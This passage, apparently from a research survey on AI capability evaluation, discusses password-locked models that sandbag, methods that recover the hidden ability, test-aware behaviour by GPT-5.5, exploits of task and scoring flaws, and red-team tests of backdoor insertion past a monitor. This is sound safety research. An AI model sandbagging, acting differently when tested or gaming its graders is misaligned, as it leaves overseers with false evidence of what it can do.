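The results for the sturdier lock only partly agree with *The Elicitation Game*. Supplying the first words worked on the base model, but neither prompting technique got the instruct model much above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Other prompts might have done better. A researcher who tried only these two techniques would have concluded that the instruct model knew almost nothing.

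*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) disputes the finding that steering fails. Earlier steering methods push a model's internal values in some direction, whereas this one sets a few of those values to the levels they have when the model performs honestly. On eleven models that Le and colleagues trained themselves with plain locks, it recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice science questions, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. On Hofstätter and colleagues' models with plain locks, the new steering method recovered 99% for the instruct version of Mistral-7B, 94% for the base version and 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

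They also locked four models on programming tasks from MBPP:

| Model | Drop in pass@1 without the password | Share that the edit recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 39 points | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58 points | 92% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 24 points | 105% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 points | 39% |

The first three models specialise in code. Qwen3-4B is a general model, and the same edit also lowered its score by 22 points when the password was present, so the edit damaged its coding ability as well as unlocking some of it. Le and colleagues' results show that fine-tuning isn't the only way to recover hidden coding ability. But all four models had plain locks, so the results don't contradict Hofstätter and colleagues' claim about the sturdier lock on code.

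The edit also relied on the password, which an outside tester wouldn't have. Le and colleagues worked out the right internal values by recording the model with and without the password. In one test without the password, the share recovered fell to about 28%.

Even fine-tuning can fail to recover most of a hidden ability. When Le and colleagues built their own version of the sturdier lock, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. Yet in Niyigaba and colleagues' test, four examples seem to have been enough to bring the base model with the original sturdier lock to 58%. The two versions probably differ in strength, so a result for one version may not hold for another.

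How much of a hidden ability training recovers also depends on the kind of training and the quality of the examples. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, failed to recover the coding ability of a strongly locked Qwen3-14B, while about 100 steps of training on correct examples recovered it fully. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from a weaker model, their scores rose above the weaker model's but stayed below the target.

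### What combining methods adds

How much a second method adds depends on the model and on how much the first method has already raised its score. Niyigaba and colleagues switched off a small set of internal components that behaved differently when a model was underperforming, and combined this with the two prompting techniques. On the locked Mistral models, switching off the components added between 0 and 1.4 points to the scores from prompting alone. They also tested Llama-3.3-70B, which they had not locked but told to answer wrongly. Five solved examples brought it to 20.0% on a general knowledge test, and also switching off the components raised this to 47.1%.

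Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps if the model first trained on mediocre examples. When a model almost never writes a correct program, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward, and training on even mediocre examples can produce enough correct programs for it to begin working.

### Larger models and a code lock that a prompt opened

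*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team locked some models and another team had to identify them. The locked models were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is about ten times the size of Mistral-7B. The final round had two locked models, and training on a single correct example recovered their full hidden ability on every task where they underperformed.

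Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden ability. The second team tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. One locked model, Cedar, improved less than some ordinary models did. Its tasks included multiple-choice questions, so prompting can fail to unlock a model on these as well as on code.

However, a prompt that contains no information about the task can sometimes unlock code, as an earlier practice round showed with Tarun, a model locked only on code. Tarun scored 41% on BigCodeBench without its password and 54% with it. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that described it as "a helpful, harmless and honest language model" reliably recovered its ability, and the same prompt had no effect on the original model. Tarun had a simpler lock than the later models, and the researchers found this prompt only after they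 knew which models were locked.

The contest also shows that training can raise a locked model's score above its score with the password. Another locked model, Oak, solved 28% of a set of computer security challenges without its password and 41% with it. The original Llama model had solved 56%, so the locking had probably done some lasting damage. After training on one example, Oak's score rose by about 35 points to roughly 63%, above the original model's score. Some of that gain must come from something other than the ability that the password unlocks.

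### Why code might differ from multiple choice

Hofstätter and colleagues' results differed between their two tasks, but they don't show why. The length of the answer may be one reason. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, while a program may run to hundreds of tokens, and one bad line can make it fail. If a prompt gave a locked model a 99% chance of working at full ability on each token, the model would produce a one-token answer without a lapse 99% of the time, but a 200-token program only 0.99^200, or about 13%, of the time. This calculation assumes that lapses are independent and that any lapse ruins the answer. Real lapses wouldn't be independent, and many wouldn't ruin the answer, so it only illustrates how the same prompt could succeed on one task and fail on the other.

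Le and colleagues found some evidence consistent with this when they applied their edit to one of Hofstätter and colleagues' models with the sturdier lock. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when the test measured only which answer letter the model favoured. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share recovered with coherent text was only 35%. Picking the right letter was evidently easier to restore than writing. But they edited the model rather than changing the prompt, and the test did not involve code.

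Long answers may make prompting harder, but they may also explain why fine-tuning does so well on code. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer teaches the model more than a single letter does and is harder to memorise. That would explain why a few programs were enough for fine-tuning, while multiple choice took hundreds of examples.

The locks themselves could also be a cause. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a recovery score depends on how firmly the lock took hold as well as on the recovery method. If the sturdier lock held more firmly on code than on multiple choice, prompting would do worse on code even if answer length made no difference. To separate the explanations, researchers could lock one model on a set of programming problems, then ask it both to choose the correct program from four and to write the program itself. If length is the reason, prompting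 should do much better on the multiple-choice test.

### How far the results apply to ordinary models

Because a trained lock is artificial, tests on it can make fine-tuning look more or less effective than it would be on an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the task well when the password was present, so the hidden skill may have been easier to reach than a skill that an ordinary model happens not to show. They also note that a lock can follow one simple rule, whereas natural failures may depend on the context in more complicated ways. In a small experiment with simple number functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

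The sturdier lock may make prompting seem less effective than it usually is. Hofstätter and colleagues designed the lock to resist elicitation, and developers don't normally train a coding model to ignore helpful prompts. The code result shows that prompting can miss an ability completely, which matters when developers use a low score as evidence that a model is safe. The result doesn't show how often prompting misses an ability in a model without a lock.

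A bigger difference is why the models fail. A locked model's prompt already contains everything the task requires, since adding a password with no information is enough for the model to succeed. An ordinary model may fail on a short prompt because the prompt doesn't specify what the user wants. A password wouldn't help with the one-line request to sort the even numbers, but another sentence of description would. Wu and colleagues' security reminder is closer to a password, because it improved GPT-5.6 Sol's code without identifying any flaw.

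Fine-tuning an ordinary model on solved tasks from a benchmark can raise its score by bringing out a skill or by teaching the model what that benchmark's vague descriptions usually mean. The second kind of gain would not help users whose requests follow other conventions.

Training might also teach a new skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training, and that both can improve with more examples. With a locked model, researchers can use the password to check whether the ability was already there. They have no such check for an ordinary model, and Taylor and colleagues found that training on one example sometimes raised the scores of models they had not locked. One of these models gained 10 points on difficult science questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose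 to nearly 100% after they saw one good game, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves.

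## Whether a score describes the model or the prompt

Evaluators get a different score from an ordinary model with each kind of prompt, and they have no password to reveal the score they should aim for. Which score they should report depends on what readers want to know, such as how dangerous the model could be or how well it will serve ordinary users.

### Four scores from one model

A score belongs to a whole test arrangement, which we can write as a function of five things:

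S(M, P, H, B, T)

A score S depends on the model M, the rule P that turns each task into a prompt, the scaffold H, the budget B of tokens, time and attempts, and the set T of tasks with their hidden tests. S is the share of tasks that the model would pass on average over many runs, since its output varies between runs. The statement "This model scores 60%" specifies M but not P, H, B or T.

The token budget alone can greatly affect a score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

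Even when only the prompt varies, an evaluator can report four different quantities. The table shows them for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on ParEval's 60 OpenMP tasks, using Zi and colleagues' results. Here p₀ is the benchmark's official prompt, w(p) is the share of users who write a prompt like p, and A is the set of prompts the evaluator allows.

| What the evaluator reports | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
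| Official score | S(p₀) | 0.667 |
| Average score | The sum of w(p) × S(p) over the prompts people use | 0.575, if half the users give only the signature and half write the official prompt |
| Best score | The highest S(p) for any p in A | 0.967, if A includes the fullest prompt |
| Performance curve | S(p) at each level of detail | 0.483 with the signature only, 0.800 with 200 words, 0.967 with the fullest prompt |

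The weights behind the 0.575 are invented, because nobody has recorded how people phrase requests for OpenMP code. Any average score needs such weights, and any best score needs a rule for which prompts belong in A. The performance curve avoids both choices, but it takes many more runs and doesn't give a single number for a ranking.

Comparing scores from different kinds of prompt can put models in the wrong order. With the official prompts, the larger Qwen model scored 0.667, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.533, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.517. With the signature only, the larger Qwen model scored 0.483. A reader who compared that score with either of the other models' official-prompt scores would wrongly conclude that the larger Qwen model was the weaker one.

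### Why danger calls for the best score

If a government wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, an average over ordinary requests is of little use. An attacker may spend weeks looking for a prompt that works. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from an AI safety research group, therefore defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how much harm a model could do in a particular setting. It describes four steps, with an example about backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program:

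1. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into the company's code.
2. The developer builds a similar task for testing, such as programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors without a monitor noticing.
3. A red team, whose members play the part of the attacker, looks for the prompts and other methods that make the model most effective.
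4. The developer uses the results to estimate a limit on the harm in real use.

At first sight a test can't supply an upper bound. The red team tries only some of the allowed prompts, so we know only that

best score among the prompts tried ≤ best score among all allowed prompts.

The red team's result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. It becomes an upper bound on what attackers can get only with a further premise:

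best score that attackers reach ≤ best score that the red team reached.

This premise is mainly about people. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists and are probably more skilled, and both groups can read the same published research on prompting.

The premise fails if a developer releases the model's parameters publicly, because no red team can match everyone who might work on the model in later years. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results become worrying.

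The bound can also fail because the model does worse in the test than it would in use. A model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also avoid harmful tasks, or imitate how a human would do a task when another strategy would work better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training an agent to copy people might hide some of its ability. Further training removes sandbagging only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks and the training penalises it. The tests on locked models showed that prompting alone can miss a hidden coding ability.

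The post argues that models at the time it was written were barely capable of planning to sandbag, but that is less reassuring now. According to OpenAI, the testing organisation Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, so its behaviour gave little sign of sandbagging. However, in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the control condition.

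### How testers look for the best score

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the UK government's testers work. They try prompts that encourage planning, give the model tools, generate several answers and choose the best, and have copies of the model criticise each other. Their checklist includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study and keeping information about the test tasks from leaking into the methods they are tuning. They also record the techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. This makes a low score more convincing, because a reader can see how hard the testers tried.

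The institute also distinguishes between kinds of attacker by their technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. Someone who knows chemistry can write a more exact prompt about chemistry and can tell whether the answer is right. So each kind of attacker has a separate best score, taken over the prompts that such a person could write.

The institute justifies this effort partly with research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports similar figures and defines a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks, and a better prompt raises this to 50%. If reaching 50%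 with the old prompt would take five times as much training compute, the gain is 5C / C = 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated each technique's gain from published results and ran no experiments. Most gains were above 5 and some were above 20. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tasks, but less on others. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave more than 9 on many benchmarks. On HumanEval, an agent that searched through possible programs gave more than 10, but it cost about 80 times as much to run.

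These figures are dated, because they come from models of 2023 and earlier, and current models reason step by step without being asked. They cover tools and fine-tuning as well as prompts, and a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a model five times better trained in general. Still, they show that testers in 2023 who used one plain prompt could have badly underestimated a model. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers keep a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model's measured ability reaches the level they consider dangerous.

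### When the prompt contains the solution

If a prompt contains a working program and tells the model to repeat it, almost any model can pass. The best score over all possible prompts is therefore close to 100% for nearly every model on nearly every task, so evaluators can't use it to distinguish strong models from weak ones. A best score is informative only if the evaluator also specifies what a prompt may contain.

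Zi and colleagues' most detailed prompts come close to this extreme. The team required these prompts to work for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, so we can't use that model's score of 0.967 to measure its knowledge.

An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities should allow only prompts that the attacker in question could write. If a prompt works only because it explains the attack in full, its writer already knew how to carry out the attack, and the model has added little except perhaps speed. Ordinary coding ability involves no particular user, so evaluators need a more general rule. Each of the four candidates below prevents only some kinds of cheating.

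| Rule | What it keeps out | What it still lets in |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's author has not seen the solution | Descriptions written from the reference solution | A method that an expert works out alone |
| One prompt text for all tasks | A separate hint for each task | A long text that contains every solution |
| Prompts chosen on separate tasks | Solutions to the test tasks, and prompts that won by luck | General advice that suits the whole benchmark |
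| Hints reported as separate levels | Nothing, but it labels the help | Levels that mean different things on different benchmarks |

A rule that prompts must be written without knowledge of the solution would have excluded the descriptions that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the correct programs. But a specialist in parallel programming could read the original prefix-sum task, think of splitting the list into chunks, and write much the same hint. The rule restricts where the information comes from, but what matters is how much of the problem it solves. A language model that writes prompts may also have memorised the solutions in training, and its instructions won't show this.

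The rule can also be too strict. Some repository tasks require a function name that a model could learn only by reading the tests. Supplying that name in the prompt breaks the rule but makes the test fairer. Evaluators should fix such tasks for every model before comparing prompts, so that nobody mistakes the fix for elicitation.

One possible rule is to use the same prompt for all tasks. A general instruction such as "check the edge cases before you answer" meets this rule and can't contain the solutions to 60 different problems. The security reminder that nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working and secure code also meets it. But the rule doesn't limit the prompt's length. Sixty short functions fit easily into a current model's prompt, and the model would only have to find the right one.

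The rule does prevent a less obvious kind of inflation. If an evaluator may pick the best prompt for each task separately, luck raises the score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any given task, whatever the wording. Zi and colleagues used 41 wordings per task. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 41 wordings works is 1 − 0.9^41, or about 99%. The evaluator could then report a best score of about 99% for a model that fails nine times out of ten. Picking prompts this way is a form of pass@k, and a fair comparison would give the model 41 attempts with the original prompt.

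An evaluator can choose the prompt that scores highest on one set of tasks and report its score on another set. Including solutions to the first set in the prompt then doesn't raise the reported score, and neither does a wording that did well on the first set by chance. For example, suppose 240 prompts each have a true score of 50%, and the evaluator measures each on 100 tasks. If the measurement errors are independent, the highest measured score will be about 64% on average, but the prompt that got it will score around 50% on new tasks.

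The weakness of this rule is that the two sets may be too similar. If both contain variations on prefix sums, a prompt that explains how to compute them in parallel will help on both. A company that needs only that kind of program can legitimately use such a prompt, but the resulting score would exaggerate the model's ability at parallel programming in general.

The evaluator can allow any hint and report a separate score for each level of help, as Zhao and colleagues did with their speedrun hints. This loses no information, and it distinguishes a model that can implement a method from one that can also find it. Even a short prompt can contain a lot of help, as the 25-word summary for prefix sums did by describing the whole method. The label for each level should therefore describe the help given, for example "goal only", "goal and name of the method" or "goal and all steps", with the word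 count as a side note.

The rules work best together. If testers use separate tasks to choose one prompt text, others can reproduce the best score it gives, and that score doesn't depend on knowing the solutions. Any help specific to a task then belongs in a separate level. Together, the rules would still underestimate what an expert gets from a model by writing a careful prompt for each problem, which only a study with real experts could measure.

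### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Philosophy offers another way to decide which prompts count. On the simplest definition, a model can do a task if it does so reliably with some combination of prompts, settings and tools. Like Greenblatt and colleagues' distinction, this definition allows that a model may have an ability without showing it. But it sets no limit on the prompt, so a model also counts as able to solve any task whose solution is in the prompt.

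Philosophers have long analysed human ability by saying that a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. A recent account adapts this to language models. On this account, a model can do a task if there is some setup in which, reliably across examples of the task, its output is correct when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

The word "directed" doesn't have to imply that the model has intentions. One version of the account uses two checks: the output should change when someone changes a part of the prompt that matters to the task, and stay the same when they change a part that doesn't.

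Suppose a prompt asks for a function that sorts the even numbers in a list and also contains a correct program for the task. The model returns that program and passes. A tester can then change the request to odd numbers and leave the old program in the prompt. If the model returns the old program again, it probably copied the first time too, so its earlier pass is not evidence that it can write the function. The same test also detects memorised solutions, because a model that is reciting one tends to repeat it after the task changes.

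This account also explains why some prompts seem to reveal an ability and others to add one. The insecure code that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote without a reminder is poor evidence about its ability to write secure code, because nothing suggests that the output was aimed at security. The reminder changed what the output was aimed at. Advice to reason step by step instead raises the chance that an attempt will succeed.

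Comparing two models on the same prompt can be unfair if the prompt suits one and hinders the other. An evaluator should look for the prompt that works best for each model.

However, the account doesn't settle the dispute about partial hints. Suppose the prompt outlines how to compute running totals in parallel, and someone changes the request to running products. A good model will adapt the outline by replacing addition with multiplication, so its output passes both checks. The model can clearly turn an outline into parallel code, but whether it can "do parallel programming" depends on whether finding the outline is part of the task, which the evaluator has to decide in advance. The account also makes inability hard to prove. One good arrangement is enough to show that a model can do a task, so however many prompts have failed, an untried one might still show that it can.

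*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. A single failure doesn't count as evidence of a weakness, because the cause may be ambiguous wording, an unlucky run or software that misread the answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solves about two-thirds of the tasks with the official prompts (0.667) and nearly all of them when the steps are supplied (0.967). Under this definition, both scores describe the model under the stated conditions.

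### The case for testing many prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that a score from a single prompt is weak evidence of a model's ability. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, mostly small language puzzles, with up to a few hundred paraphrases of each instruction. In the two benchmarks with the most paraphrases, wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of 25 tasks. In one task, the model picks which of two words rhymes with a third. Replacing a comma with a colon in the question raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, from 8% to 85%.

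They propose different scores for different purposes. A company that will put every request into one fixed template should look at the highest score over the paraphrases. A developer describing a new model should report the average. For someone choosing a model for many uses, they combine the two:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On one rhyming task, Vicuna-13B had a maximum of 0.74 but an average of only 0.15, so its combined score was 0.74 × 0.41 = 0.30. A model with a slightly lower maximum of 0.70 but an average of 0.65 would get a combined score of 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.67, more than twice as high.

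Their maximum avoids the problem of prompts that contain the solution, because every prompt in the set is supposed to give the same information in different words. When they checked the paraphrases by hand, between 84% and 90% were correct, and removing the faulty ones hardly changed the rankings. But their average gives every paraphrase the same weight, and a language model wrote most of them. The average measures how well a model copes with rewording, which may differ from how well it copes with what people type.

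For four OpenAI models, the official prompt scored higher than the estimated average over its paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. An official score can therefore overstate the performance users get, even if their requests contain the same information. All the models in the study are from 2023 or earlier, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current models.

### The case for typical prompts

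A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how well the model handles its staff's requests. Many of those requests will leave out the desired behaviour, as most of the bug requests in RealSWE did. Tests that use complete and carefully checked descriptions don't measure how well the model handles such requests.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testers from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper advises that a test of a model's usefulness in an application should approximate real use in prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty.

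Testing on typical prompts also has drawbacks. Users learn and their tools change, so prompts sampled one year may not represent those written the next. The score also depends on both the model's skill and the habits of the users sampled. If a school and a software company test the same model on their own users' requests, their results may differ widely and both be correct. An average score also doesn't show which requests fail. A company could fix many failures by telling its staff to state the result they expect, but it would learn this only by scoring requests with and without that detail separately.

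Typical prompts are the wrong choice for measuring how dangerous a model is. Most users never try to misuse a model, so a score averaged over their requests would be close to zero no matter how much harm an expert could do with it.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some of the variation between prompts comes from the scoring method rather than the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings of each instruction, and scored the answers in two ways. The older methods checked for an exact form of answer or compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. In the newer method, another language model was given the correct answer and judged whether the tested model's answer meant the same.

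On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, perhaps a slip for 1.7, because 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't span 17 points.) The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across wordings, with an average correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30, where 1 would mean that every wording produced the same order.

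This is good evidence that rigid scoring can make a model look erratic, but wording still matters. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models was only 0.50 even with the judge. When people checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions, they gave the same verdict for all 12 wordings on 52% of them. On the other half or so, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. Such changes can cancel out in the average, as they did when Akli and colleagues introduced typing errors into contest problems.

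Hua and colleagues used no coding benchmarks. Hidden tests check only how a program behaves when run, so they should be less rigid than a search for an exact phrase. The study's nearest comparison is MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which the older scoring software recognised equivalent expressions. Rankings on MATH were about equally stable under both scoring methods, at 0.96. But tests of code can be rigid in other ways, such as rejecting correct code because of a name, as happened in the TLA+ experiment.

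The finding doesn't apply to prompts that omit information, such as the desired behaviour, because all 12 wordings described the same task. If a score drops after only a rewording, the evaluator should check the scoring before attributing the drop to the model. But better scoring can't replace a requirement that was removed from the prompt.

### What evaluators and laboratories disclose

Readers can apply these distinctions only if evaluators describe their prompts, and for years many didn't. Mizrahi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the reports on GPT-4, Gemini and other well-known models left out the instructions used in testing. Developers may have had a good reason to omit them, since published test material can end up in training data.

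Two reviews from 2025 found that reports on dangerous abilities were still incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared developers' reports on chemical and biological risks and found that none listed elicitation conditions in enough detail. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists methods developers said they used, including tools, repeated attempts and prompts revised after studying failures. One developer reported custom training, scaffolds and prompting but didn't specify which tests each applied to, so readers can't tell whether a low score came from a plain prompt or from weeks of elicitation.

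In 2026 several organisations published advice on this. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in a notice about its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". It took comments on the draft until 31 March.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates how a model produces answers from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should score every model the same way, but they may use different prompts if they want to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what it could do with a better one. Evaluators who revise their prompts should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The network warns that evaluators can fit their prompts too closely to a test, and can also fail to draw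 out all that a model can do, so a model's best score can overstate how well it does ordinary tasks and understate what a determined expert could get from it.

In its playbook of May 2026, OpenAI matches the test arrangement to the claim:

| Claim | Arrangement it needs |
|---|---|
| The system can do this kind of task | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would have |
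| System A is better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set of them |
| The safeguards hold | The strongest credible attack, within a stated budget |

OpenAI recommends calling the score a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $500 on average. That may be cheap for an attacker, even though a 2% success rate looks like failure.

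OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long cyber tasks when its scaffold condenses earlier steps to keep important information available, so testers who leave this out will underestimate the model. OpenAI advises outside evaluators on getting the best from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. Using a tool that customers have makes the test more realistic. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing different companies' models, and models developed with Codex in mind might have an advantage in that comparison.

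High scores need checking as well. The testing group METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that exploited flaws in the tasks or scoring. More elicitation gives a model more chances to find such flaws, so an evaluator who reports a best score has particular reason to read the answers that earned it.

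OpenAI's list of what reports should contain covers the claim, the tasks, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for errors. It includes prompts as part of the scaffold and has no separate entry for who wrote them or what the writers had seen. This is a serious omission for code, because two reports could name the same model, scaffold and budget and still give scores 30 points apart if one team wrote its prompts from the reference solutions.

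### What a report must state

To tell whether a score is an official, average or best score, a reader needs the text of the prompts, or at least a full example and a description of the rest. The reader also needs to know how the evaluators chose the prompts and what the same model scored with less help. The table gives these facts for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score of 0.967.

| What to state | Entry for this score |
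|---|---|
| The claim | The model can write short parallel functions when the prompt describes the steps |
| Tasks and scoring | 60 OpenMP tasks from ParEval, scored with hidden tests |
| Model settings and budget | One answer per task, always choosing the most likely token |
| Scaffold | None |
| Contents of the prompts | Code to load, function signature and a step-by-step description, different for each task |
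| Who wrote the descriptions | GPT-4.1, after seeing the original prompt and the reference solution |
| How the team selected them | It edited or regenerated 19 that did not meet the required score with this same model |
| Scores with less help | 0.667 with the official prompt, 0.483 with the signature only |

The report should also say whether the evaluators checked for memorised solutions, refusals, faulty tasks, and answers that exploited the scoring, and how the cases they found changed the result. Evaluators who keep their prompts private to protect a benchmark can still fill in every entry in the table.
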